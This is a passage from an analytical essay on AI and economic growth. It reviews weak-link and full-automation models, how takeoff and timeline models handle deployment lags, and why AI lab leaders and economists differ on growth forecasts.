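Making office work infinitely productive only doubles output, and most of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. B. Demirer and colleagues' model of software also has diminishing returns, which is why far more code led to only slightly more releases.

The example leaves out what happens to the office workers. If they all retrained and did physical work as well as the existing physical workers, B would double and output would quadruple. People might also work less. *AI anxiety* cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath's point that higher productivity need not mean much faster growth if households respond by working fewer hours. If nobody changed jobs and physical workers cut their hours by a tenth, output would be 1.8 instead of 2.

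The last few tasks to be automated have the largest effect on output. If AI did 90% of tasks at no cost and the people doing the rest were no more productive than before, output would rise tenfold. At 99%, it would rise a hundredfold.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied automation in the American economy over the past 70 years and in selected industries over the past 40. They found that, within individual tasks, the productivity of capital had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. On their account, the main benefit of automation is that it moves tasks from people to machines, whose productivity grows faster. They then used these results to simulate an economy in which AI gradually automates both production and research.

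*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, output is only 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3% a year, and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and a model fitted to 70 years of ordinary automation may underestimate the effect of a technology that spreads much faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) had already shown the general result that weak links can keep growth steady even when automation is nearly complete.

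Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reaches a very different result with a model that also includes weak links. In its default simulation, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires 50% to 70% of tasks to be automated. Epoch AI acknowledges that the timing depends on how easily some tasks can substitute for others.

Weak links can go together with very fast growth. In a rough calculation using Epoch AI's default for substitution between tasks, making 30% of tasks free and moving their workers to the remaining tasks would multiply output by about 2.5. Weak links would keep output from rising further, but reaching that level in five years would mean growth of about 20% a year. So to rule out a few years of explosive growth, even someone who accepts weak links has to argue that automation will be slow or that tasks are very poor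 substitutes for each other.

### When people do no essential work

Weak links stop limiting growth in this way if machines can do all of them. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with AGI, which Restrepo defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into any work that people do. He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests food, energy and science as examples. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of other work, which he calls *supplementary* and which may include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

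In the model, people or computers can do any task:

work done = labour + computing power / α

Here α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. As computing power becomes abundant, the economy eventually uses it in every bottleneck task. Ignoring supplementary work, output is then:

output = k × (computing power + the computing power needed to replace all workers)

The constant k is the output from one unit of computing power. In the earlier example, unlimited office work was useless without more physical work. Here labour and computing power are added together, so output can keep rising even if the number of workers never rises. Output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power.

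Economic growth driven by computing power could be extremely fast. The world's computing capacity grew by about 29% a year between 1980 and 2007, based on Restrepo's figures. If AI also does the scientific work, the economy's growth rate is (1 + 1/β) times that of computing power, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a β of 2, the economy would grow by about 44% a year if computing power grew by 29%. Restrepo says this is not a "singularity", because growth would keep accelerating only if the growth of computing power did too.

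His results describe the long run, and AGI might arrive long before there is enough computing power to run much of it. He puts the world's computing capacity at around 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. If each AGI worker needed as much computing power as a brain, the world's computers could run only 1,000 to 100,000 of them. These figures are very rough, and the capacity estimate dates from early 2023, before developers built many of today's data centres. AGI might also need less computing power than a brain.

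Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of transition. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when the economy has enough capacity to make this worthwhile, which may be long after the capability arrives. If computing power is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as somebody works out how. The second case assumes no delays from regulators, reviewers or reorganisation. Physical tasks are another problem, because the "computing power" they need has to include energy, which has grown much more slowly than computing capacity.

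Models of full automation also differ on wages. Cunningham (2025) summarises simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates everything within 20 years, growth reaches 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%. In Restrepo's model, workers as a group never earn less than before AGI, because they could always set up an AI-free zone and carry on as they did. This result holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers in an AI-free zone would still need land and energy, and they might have to outbid data centres for them.

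### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce an explosion. They nevertheless consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, because they think it would require five assumptions to hold together. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, which they do not intend as a forecast. (Moll has also made a bet, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), against 15% growth in any year through 2033.)

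The first assumption is fast automation across the whole economy. Slow reorganisation and the small size of Waymo's fleet are good reasons to doubt it. But if Epoch AI's simulation is right, automating 30% of tasks is enough, and AI might reach that share through office work alone.

People must also keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 30% a year and the output of everything else by 1%. If automated goods make up 80% of spending, the economy grows by about 24%. If they become so cheap that their share falls to 20%, it grows by less than 7%. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the person providing the service. Restrepo doubts that people will insist on a human. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, never gets tired and is always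 available, and asks who would still visit a person. I find this more convincing for medicine than for live music, where the performer is much of what people pay for, but medicine is the larger industry.

The third assumption is that somebody buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes how automation could move income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners who already have nearly everything they want. Total demand might then fall. However, owners who don't want more goods can invest in more machines, which also counts towards GDP, and governments can tax the owners and give the money to people who will spend it. Investment can't replace consumption forever if firms doubt that they will find customers, so the outcome depends heavily on how governments respond.

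The weakest of the five objections seems to be that AI could hold back growth by causing cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. An economy growing at 15% a year would recover from a sudden 5% loss of output in less than five months, and AI can also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Repeated attacks would be more serious, particularly if firms responded by disconnecting their AI systems.

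The final assumption is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. Replacing workers with today's kind of machines would not be enough. If machines produced everything, capital was worth three years of output and firms invested a quarter of output, the capital stock would grow by 8.3% a year before wear and tear, or 3.3% if 5% of it wore out each year. In Restrepo's model, however, output needs only more computing power to grow. Computing power has grown so fast largely because chips kept improving, so his result still depends on rapid progress in at least chipmaking, though not on explosive progress in every science.

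The five conditions are a good guide to where an explosion might fail, but multiplying their probabilities would probably make it look too unlikely. If each had a 70% chance, the product would be only 17%. That calculation assumes the conditions are independent, but an AI that could automate research would probably also be good at automating office work and finding security flaws. And if automating 30% of tasks is enough, the first condition doesn't have to hold in full.

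### Competence and coordination

Replacing an individual worker may also matter less than replacing a whole organisation. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economic transformation depends on AI reaching thresholds in both competence and coordination. Competence is an AI's skill at individual tasks such as coding and mathematics, and coordination is the ability of AI agents to work together.

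In Imas's summary, a single agent is the "wrong economic object" because the economy changes through competition between organisations. How it changes depends on whether AI becomes "supercompetent", "supercooperative" or both, which the essay calls artificial superintelligence.

The cost of coordinating work limits the size of firms. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm grows until organising one more activity internally costs more than buying it from outside. Ten employees form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, while 100 employees form 4,950, which is one reason big companies have so many managers and meetings. If AI agents could share information and divide up work easily, one firm might do work that now takes hundreds. Imas and his colleagues think such improvements may bring the visible economic transformation, although most benchmarks do not measure them.

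If AI agents coordinate poorly, that would help to explain why impressive benchmark scores have had so little effect on the economy. Coordination is itself a capability, so part of what looks like a deployment lag would be a missing skill. A developer could test this by giving a hundred agents and a human company the same large project, budget and deadline.

They also expect AI to affect wages before employment or market structure. For example, an employer with a cheap AI alternative could offer new staff lower pay long before it replaced anyone. But many firms avoid cutting pay and find it easier to stop hiring, so employment could fall first in some occupations. In Restrepo's model, the order is also less definite. When computing power is plentiful, employment in a newly automated task falls at once, while the wages of the people who did it can rise or fall.

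### What GDP misses

AI could make people better off without much effect on GDP, which mostly values things at their market price. If a million people each use a free chatbot to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $300, GDP counts whatever else they spend the $300 million on, but not the wills.

In the Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI*, Tim Worstall says a couple of hundred engineers provided free calls on Messenger and WhatsApp for about 4 billion people. He argues that the statistics count the engineers' hours but none of the calls. This is somewhat exaggerated, because GDP counts the advertising that helps pay for free services. Missing value also distorts the growth rate only if it is growing faster than the rest of the economy. If free services had always been worth an extra 5% of GDP, leaving them out would not change measured growth.

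AI can also raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive. Messer points out that spending on data centres counts as investment and that, without it, recent American growth would look weaker. Imported chips offset some of this, since GDP excludes imports. A rise in GDP during the construction boom is therefore poor evidence that firms are using AI well.

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better measure of economic transformation. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), it grew by 2.3% a year in the United States from 1947 to 2007 and has averaged 1.6% since. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a mid-2026 post in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, describes recent growth as "decently robust" but nothing amazing, even though its author thinks AGI is "certainly here". Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, says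 that AI is visible in investment and share prices but not yet in the productivity statistics.

Official forecasters do not expect economic growth to change much. *AI's phony war?*, from Faster, Please!, reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project US GDP growth below 2% a year for the next decade.

An effect as small as Acemoglu estimates would be almost impossible to see in these figures. If productivity growth returned from 1.6% to its earlier average of 2.3%, the increase would be about ten times his estimate, and it could have causes unrelated to AI. Several years of growth at Moll and Imas's 4% to 5% would be much easier to see.

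## How timeline and takeoff models represent lags

Most models of AI and economic growth start from AI's abilities. Timeline models estimate when those abilities will arrive, and takeoff models estimate how quickly AI will go from doing some of people's work to doing nearly all of it. Whether their results are also forecasts of economic change depends on how the modeller treats the deployment lag. The results can look like such forecasts because they often come with graphs of world output or definitions that mention the industrial revolution.

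Some models leave lags out. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report and the AI Futures Project's timelines model do this, and Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) mostly does too. Others add a chosen lag as a separate step, as in the McKinsey Global Institute's *A Future That Works* (2017) and Chen's stress test of rapid adoption. Delays can also result from something else in the model, such as the difficulty of making enough chips, as some do in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025).

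| Model | Main output | RAND's stage | Deployment lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI, median 2053 on Davidson's figures | Capability | Left out |
| AI Futures Project | An automated coder inside an AI company | Capability | Left out |
| Davidson | AI that could "readily" automate all cognitive tasks, median 2043 | Capability, with a year's allowance | Mostly left out |
| McKinsey | Half of work activities automated, around 2055 | Deployment | Chosen |
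| Chen | Labour's share of income, with no calendar dates | Deployment and impact | Chosen |
| GATE | Automation and growth under the user's own assumptions | All three | Partly produced by the model |

### Dates with no customers in them

Cotra defines transformative AI by its impact, but she forecasts the year in which somebody could afford to train it. She starts with a wide range of biologically inspired estimates of how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms. In her model, better algorithms reduce this requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase the computation a developer can buy, until it is enough to train the system.

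As Davidson describes Cotra's assumptions, algorithms and chips each become twice as efficient every two and a half years. Together, these gains make a training run ten times cheaper about every four years. A thousandfold increase in the computation required should therefore delay the system by about 12 years. This matches Davidson's comparison, in which raising the requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 operations moves Cotra's date from 2050 to 2062.

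This calculation does not depend on whether customers use the system, so the date would be the same if every hospital banned it or every firm adopted it within a week.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder", an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company, will exist. The company might use it for months before selling it to anyone, so slow adoption at other firms doesn't directly affect the milestone. It could affect the milestone indirectly by leaving the developer with less money for chips.

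### Davidson's "readily"

Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and he includes the mental part of manual jobs, such as a plumber working out what is wrong. He chose 20% somewhat arbitrarily. It corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, because roughly half of the world's $100 trillion annual output goes to labour.

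By his definition, AI can *readily* perform a task if:

1. it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and change their workflows so that AI could do the task in practice; and
2. they could finish those changes within a year if they made it one of their priorities.

To *automate* the task, there must also be enough computing power to replace everybody who does it.

This definition of a capability takes account of one part of the deployment lag, the time that firms need to adapt, but ignores avoidable delay. Suppose an AI could close a firm's accounts, but only after the firm had spent three years reorganising its records. Davidson would say that the AI can't yet readily do the task. If the firm could make the changes in six months but waited ten years to make them, he would say that the AI can.

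The one-year allowance also makes takeoff look faster. Automating a fifth of a job is hard because the same person usually does all the tasks and each depends on the others. A firm might need years to separate out the tasks that a weak AI can do, so that AI doesn't count as readily able to do them. A system that can do the whole job needs much less reorganisation. The first AI that can readily do 20% of tasks may therefore already be fairly close to doing all of them.

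Davidson's simulations combine Cotra's approach with economists' models of automation, as the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains. They give a median date of 2043 for AI that could readily automate all tasks, and a median of about three years to get there from AI that could readily automate 20% of them. When Davidson assumes that AGI needs far less computation to train, the 2043 date moves up to about 2034.

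Apart from the allowance in the definition, the model has no deployment lag. As soon as AI can automate a task, it does so throughout the economy, and the people who did that task move immediately to other work. Two of Davidson's intermediate results show how much this assumption could matter. In his best-guess scenario, going from 20% to 100% would take about 12 years if AI did nothing to speed up research or the economy during takeoff. With immediate deployment it takes about five, because AI helps improve algorithms and chips and enlarges the economy that pays for them.

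A realistic lag would give an answer between five and 12 years, so slow deployment can delay AGI itself by up to seven years on these figures. Davidson doesn't expect large lags where they would matter most, since AI developers and chipmakers can use AI internally without satisfying many regulators or winning over distrustful customers. He used his judgement to adjust for lags and other omissions. His own median for takeoff stayed at three years, but his 80th percentile rose from the simulations' 7.6 years to 10.

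The missing lag distorts the model's economic growth figures more than its date for the capability. The median doubling time of world output is 8.4 years (growth of about 9% a year) five years before AI could readily automate everything, and 0.7 years (about 170% a year) one year before. Davidson warns that these growth rates are probably too high because the model has no deployment lags, so a reader could reasonably accept his date for the capability but reject his GDP projections.

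His full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", which is how fast AI improves, from "impact takeoff", which is how fast its effects grow. One measure of impact takeoff is the number of years world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He thinks impact takeoff is probably more important, but it is harder to forecast because more things influence it.

### Choosing a lag

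For each kind of work activity, McKinsey's 2017 model estimated when the technology would be good enough, how long developers would need to turn it into a product, when the product would cost less than wages, and how quickly firms would then adopt it. The model projected that half of the work activities of the time would be automated by about 2055, give or take 20 years.

The model is now mainly of historical interest because its technical step predates modern language models. But its structure has an advantage over Cotra's or Davidson's for anyone interested in jobs, because a reader who thinks adoption will take ten years longer can change the last step without changing the technical one.

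Chen's model also keeps adoption separate from the technology. Chen sets the speed of its logistic adoption curve at 2.0, so the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 2.2 years. Even the fastest of the three curves that fitted the Census figures took 3.2 years, and the slowest took 8.5. (Those curves were for firms that use AI at all, and firms would presumably take longer to automate most of the feasible tasks.)

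A fast curve is reasonable in a stress test. However, Chen's list of parameters has no value for the curve's midpoint, so the results show how events might unfold once adoption starts, but not in which calendar years.

In Chen's model, the lag matters mostly because governments also take time to respond. Chen assumes that new transfer programmes take one to three years to set up, while retraining and similar reforms take three to ten. At a speed of 2.0, firms would do most of their automating before retraining had much effect. At a speed of 0.5, the same amount of automation would take almost nine years, which leaves time for several rounds of legislation.

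In Chen's simulations of fast AI improvement, a 10% transfer rate that starts within six months keeps labour's share of income above 40%. With a 3% rate that starts after more than two years, that share falls by over 40%. Some of the difference is due to the size of the transfers, but Chen also finds that longer delays deepen the crisis when the transfers stay the same size.

One weakness of this approach is that the speed of adoption doesn't depend on how good the AI is. Better AI increases the number of tasks that firms could automate, but firms still adopt it for those tasks along the same curve. In the model, a drop-in AI worker would spread no faster than a chatbot that needs constant checking.

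### Waiting for chips

Users of GATE enter their own assumptions, such as how much computation full automation would require, and the model calculates a path for automation and growth rather than a single date. In the model, a planner controls the whole economy and divides spending between chips, research, other capital and consumption to maximize the value people get from consumption over time.

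The planner can't buy unlimited chips at today's price. If x is the computing capacity added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock, *GATE*'s equation for adjustment costs implies that each unit costs this many times its normal price:

price multiple = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

Here a sets the size of the effect and χ sets how sharply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With χ = 3 and a = 1, for example, increasing the stock by half in a year would cost about 1.6 times the normal price per unit, doubling it would cost 2.3 times, and quadrupling it would cost 7 times. The planner therefore spreads the expansion over several years, even though a lag of that length is not an input to the model.

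Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thought it was better than earlier models at representing how AI revenue pays for more chip factories. A delay anywhere in this loop affects the steps that follow. If AI earns less this year, for example, there will be fewer chips next year and the next model will come later.

Another delay in GATE comes from the choice between training a better model and running an existing one for longer. In one of Epoch AI's examples, running a model with 100 times as much computation improves its abilities as much as a training run ten times larger. AI can therefore become able to do a task before it is worth using, because GATE's planner uses AI for a task only when the benefits exceed the costs. If running costs fell tenfold every two years, as Newman assumed in 2023, a hundredfold cost premium would take four years to disappear.

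GATE does not model ordinary firms, so its planner never has to clean up old records, persuade a hospital's insurer or wait for a manager to trust the system. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce for good, depending on which extreme the user selects. The model has no obvious setting for testing what would happen if firms took ten years to reorganise. Making chips harder to produce would delay capability as well as deployment, because the same chips train AI and run it.

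Whether chips would be scarce depends on how hard AGI is to train. Davidson's best guess is that training it would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and that running one copy would take 10^16 operations a second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for about three trillion years. If the training run lasted a year, the same computers could then run about three trillion copies. A lack of chips therefore rarely holds back deployment in his model, whereas Restrepo's figures implied that the world could run no more than 100,000 copies.

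But if 10^28 operations were enough to train AGI, the same calculation would give only about 30,000 copies. Davidson acknowledges that this might be too few to speed up research much. So if AGI arrives early because it is easy to train, the wait for enough chips could be longer than if it arrives late.

### Sales as evidence of capability

A model that doesn't include a deployment lag can still be affected by one through the data used to calibrate it. Davidson rejects simulations in which AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy, because estimates of the AI market at the time were only $10 billion to $100 billion. Epoch AI chooses GATE's initial level of automation so that the model's spending on computing matches actual spending. In their 2026 updates, the AI Futures Project's forecasters base their dates partly on revenue.

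All these figures depend on how much people use AI as well as on what it can do. Suppose AI could already do 3% of the economy's work, but firms were slow to start paying for it, so revenue suggested only 1%. A modeller who treated revenue as a measure of capability would underestimate current AI and would probably date AGI too late. Conversely, if firms were catching up with models that had been available for years, revenue might triple while AI hardly improved, and extrapolating from revenue would give too early a date.

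Davidson's definition avoids part of this problem. If firms aren't paying for AI because they would need five years to reorganise, then by his definition AI can't readily do the work, and low sales are good evidence of that. His estimate goes wrong only if firms could have adopted AI profitably within a year but didn't.

Revenue is still useful evidence for forecasters, since people rarely keep paying for something that doesn't work. It is better evidence of a minimum level of capability than of the actual level.

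### Adding a lag to a capability forecast

Adding a typical lag to the forecast date of a capability can give the wrong deployment date, even if both numbers are right.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a capability will arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2045, with equal chance. She thinks wide use will follow after 3, 10 or 25 years, also with equal chance, and that the lag has nothing to do with the arrival date. (The numbers are invented.) There are nine equally likely results:

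| Capability arrives | 3-year lag | 10-year lag | 25-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2031 | 2038 | 2053 |
| 2032 | 2035 | 2042 | 2057 |
| 2045 | 2048 | 2055 | 2070 |

The median date for wide use to begin is 2048, six years later than the 2042 you get by adding the median lag of 10 years to the median arrival date of 2032. The nine equally likely dates for wide use are 2031, 2035, 2038, 2042, 2048, 2053, 2055, 2057 and 2070. Four of them are 2042 or earlier, so the chance that wide use has begun by 2042 is only 44%.

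This happens because the forecasts of the arrival date and the lag both have a long tail on the late side. The late arrival date is 13 years after the middle one, while the early date is only four years before it. The long lag is 15 years longer than the middle one, while the short lag is only seven years shorter. An early capability with a long lag therefore gives 2053, and a late capability with a short lag gives 2048, both later than the 2042 given by the two middle values.

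If both distributions were symmetric, the median arrival date plus the median lag would equal the median of the sums. For example, with arrival in 2028, 2032 or 2036 and lags of 3, 10 or 17 years, the median of the nine sums is 2042, which is 2032 plus 10. Averages always add this way, even when the distributions are skewed. In the original example, the average arrival date is 2035 and the average lag is about 12.7 years, so the nine dates average 2047.7.

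Real forecasts are usually lopsided in the same way. Davidson's 20th percentile for full readiness is about 11 years before his median, while his 80th is 27 years after it. Adding a ten-year lag to his 2043 median would probably give too early a median date for wide use, if the lag is at all uncertain and doesn't tend to be shorter when AGI comes late.

The two parts may well be related, though. AGI may arrive late because developers spent years making it reliable, in which case firms might adopt it quickly. Or a single cause, such as a general shortage of chips, might delay both its arrival and its use. The table shows the example with the two parts perfectly correlated.

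| Link between arrival and lag | Possible dates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nine dates, from 2031 to 2070 | 2048 |
| Late arrival means a short lag | 2042, 2048, 2053 | 2048 |
| Late arrival means a long lag | 2031, 2042, 2070 | 2042 |

The second row has the same median as the first, but its range is 11 years instead of 39. A forecaster who believed this could be fairly confident about the date of wide use but very unsure when the capability would arrive. In the third row, the median arrival date plus the median lag does equal the median date of wide use, because the middle arrival date always comes with the middle lag.

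Stronger systems can also shorten a lag that has already begun. Suppose firms would need 25 years to make full use of the first capable system, but eight years later a successor arrives that they can adopt in five. Wide use then comes 13 years after the first system. Replacing the 25-year lag with 13 years in the original example brings the median date of wide use forward from 2048 to 2042, although the median arrival date and the median lag do not change. A long lag taken from the history of electricity may therefore be too long if a much better system goes on sale while firms are still waiting to use the first.

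Davidson argues in the *Takeoff speeds report* that if delays get shorter as AI improves, impact takeoff will be faster than capabilities takeoff. For example, AI might be able to do 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2035. If the first group takes 12 years to deploy and the rest take eight, the effects arrive in 2042 and 2043, so five years of progress would reach the economy in about one. If governments removed regulations slowly over several decades, impact takeoff would instead be slower than capabilities takeoff.

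### Which lags rest on data

The evidence is strongest for lags in chip supply. Epoch AI cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for chip factories, and estimates that the stock of computing hardware depreciates by around 30% a year through failure and obsolescence. Even this evidence shows only that rapid expansion is expensive, not how expensive. That depends on χ, the most important number in the equation, so its value is partly a judgement.

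Davidson's allowance of one year for firms to adjust is a choice of definition, so data can't show it to be wrong, but a different choice would change what his dates mean. If he allowed five years, AI would count as able to do many tasks sooner, and the date for 20% of tasks would move earlier. The date for 100% might move less, since a system that can do everything presumably needs less adjustment. The measured takeoff would then be longer, even if AI improved at the same rate.

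Chen's adoption speed has the weakest support, since the only source given is the phrase "Enterprise adoption lag". The ceiling of 80% comes from research on firms' use of advanced technology, but a survey of current use can't show how much firms will eventually automate. The delays for government programmes look plausible, but Chen cites no evidence for them. McKinsey's use of adoption curves from earlier technologies is at least based on observations, though its reliability depends on how comparable AI is to those technologies.

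None of the models includes a measurement of the lag that matters most for jobs, the time between AI becoming able to do a task reliably for less than a worker's wage and most firms using AI for it. Few tasks have met that condition for long enough to measure the lag. For now, modellers have to choose a number, and publishing results for several lags, such as 3, 10 and 25 years, would be more informative than assuming no lag.

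Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI models as rigorously as researchers test climate models, by challenging their core assumptions and comparing their predictions with outcomes. Assumptions about lags may be among the easiest to check. Nobody can check Davidson's 2043 date for many years, but the speed Chen assumes implies that firms go from 10% to 50% of their eventual level of automation in just over a year. If automation of a task passed 10% of its eventual level and was still well short of 50% three years later, the assumption would be wrong for that task.

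## Lab forecasts of imminent AGI and economists' modest growth forecasts

Leaders of AI companies often say that AI will soon match the best human experts, while most economists expect the economy to keep growing at roughly its usual rate. The two groups may be forecasting different stages, they may expect different capabilities, or they may expect the same capabilities but disagree about how those would affect the economy.

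### The forecasts side by side

Moll and Imas collect several forecasts of economic growth from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to roughly 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but Douglas doesn't say in the quoted passage how long each doubling would take. Two doublings over the decade would require growth of about 15% a year, the top of Amodei's range.

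Other forecasters have addressed both AI and growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists and several other groups. In a debate that Epoch AI published in March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers there, said when they expected economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row.

| Forecaster | Capability (RAND's first stage) | Growth (RAND's third stage) |
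|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, possibly as early as 2026 | Could reach 10–15% a year |
| Moll and Imas | An explosion in capabilities is already happening | 4–5% a year is a reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 2.5% a year |
| Barnett | Enough for very fast growth in 10–15 years | Above 5% a year in 10–15 years |
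| Erdil | Able to do any remote job in about 30 years | Above 5% a year in about 35 years |

People who expect capable AI soon are not always the ones who expect fast economic growth. Moll and Imas think AI is improving explosively but doubt that growth will reach double digits soon. Erdil expects capable AI to take decades, but in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu predict that the economy will then double every year or two.

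### Do they date different stages?

Many apparent contradictions in the news are probably like RAND's example of a researcher and an economist, who can both be right if there is a long enough lag between a capability existing and it changing the economy.

Amodei allowed for a lag in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Karger and colleagues cite as an example of a forecast of transformative change. He expected that AI, after surpassing Nobel laureates, would take 5 to 10 years to deliver 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine, because experiments and clinical trials take time and institutions are slow. This was a forecast about research, and ordinary firms might well be slower. Still, the lag he expected is shorter than the decades electricity took to transform American factories.

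The economists in the survey expect a longer lag. The most common reason they gave for why transformative technology might raise growth only modestly was slow and uneven diffusion, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. Other reasons included an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

So both sides know that AI capabilities exist before people use them, but they disagree about how long the delay is. Clearer definitions would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about the effects of AI.

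Labs and economists also disagree when they forecast the same statistic, and different stages can't explain that gap. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist in the survey expected 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress was rapid. Some of this gap may come from the word "could", since an economist whose median is 5% might still think 10% possible. Even so, Amodei's warning would be odd if he thought such an outcome very unlikely.

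### Do they expect different capabilities?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points in Epoch AI's *GATE* model. Twelve are 2.8 points or lower, and the other two are 18 and 30.

The gap between the high and low estimates suggests that the modellers were considering different kinds of AI. Both high estimates, from *GATE* and from Korinek and Suh's simulations, assume that AI will eventually automate all work. Many of the low estimates are based on AI closer to the chatbots of 2023. Goldman Sachs, for example, left out physical and outdoor jobs.

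The low estimates are also not fully independent, because Acemoglu, the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model all assume that firms can profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks. If that figure is too low for today's general-purpose models, all three estimates are too low.

Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The debate between Erdil and Barnett supports him. Erdil expected AI to be able to do any remote job in about 30 years and growth to exceed 5% in about 35, a lag of only around five years. Barnett expected both fast growth and the capability for it in 10 to 15 years. They agreed that capable AI would raise growth soon after it arrived, but disagreed by a factor of about three over when it would arrive. Barnett added that Amodei's dates seemed about three times sooner than his own.

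Erdil's reasons were mostly about capability too. He thought AI had improved enormously at mathematics and programming but much less at carrying out a plan and adapting when it went wrong. His example was a Claude model that needed about 72 hours to finish an early part of a Pokémon game, although it had been trained on many guides to it. He argued that most jobs depend on these ordinary skills, which people overlook because almost everyone has them.

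He also admitted he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and AI companies' revenue. In late 2023 he expected the leading companies to take about ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue, but by the time of the debate he expected this in 2028 or 2029. As a result, he had brought forward his forecasts for AI and growth by several years.

Barnett was less sure about growth of 30% a year, giving it only a 70–80% chance even with cheap AI that matched people at everything. If that chance is 75%, such growth doesn't reach even odds until the capability is two-thirds likely to have arrived. This helps explain why he expected the capability in 10 to 15 years but the growth in 20 or slightly more.

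### A survey that holds capability constant

Karger and colleagues tested the explanations by asking people what would happen to the economy if AI reached a stated level. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Just over half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the others studied AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average.

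Respondents gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe the AI of 2030:

- *Slow*: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- *Moderate*: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
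- *Rapid*: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, and it can reduce years of research to months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

In these scenarios, AI counted as capable only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone was using it. The scenarios are therefore about when capabilities arrive, by a fairly demanding standard.

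Economists on average gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, with 45.0% for slow and 12.6% for rapid. The public gave 40.8% to slow, 41.0% to moderate and 18.1% to rapid. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62%, close to the economists' 61.4%. So economists as a group did not expect much weaker AI than the experts did, although individuals in both groups varied a lot.

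The table shows each group's median forecasts. The first figure in each cell is the overall forecast, and the second is the forecast if the rapid scenario happens. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, and it included 62.6% of adults in January 2025.

| Group | Annual growth, 2025–29 | Annual growth, 2045–49 | Adults in the labour force, 2030 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 |
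|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61% / 59% | 58.3% / 55% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60% | 60% / 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62% / 59% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
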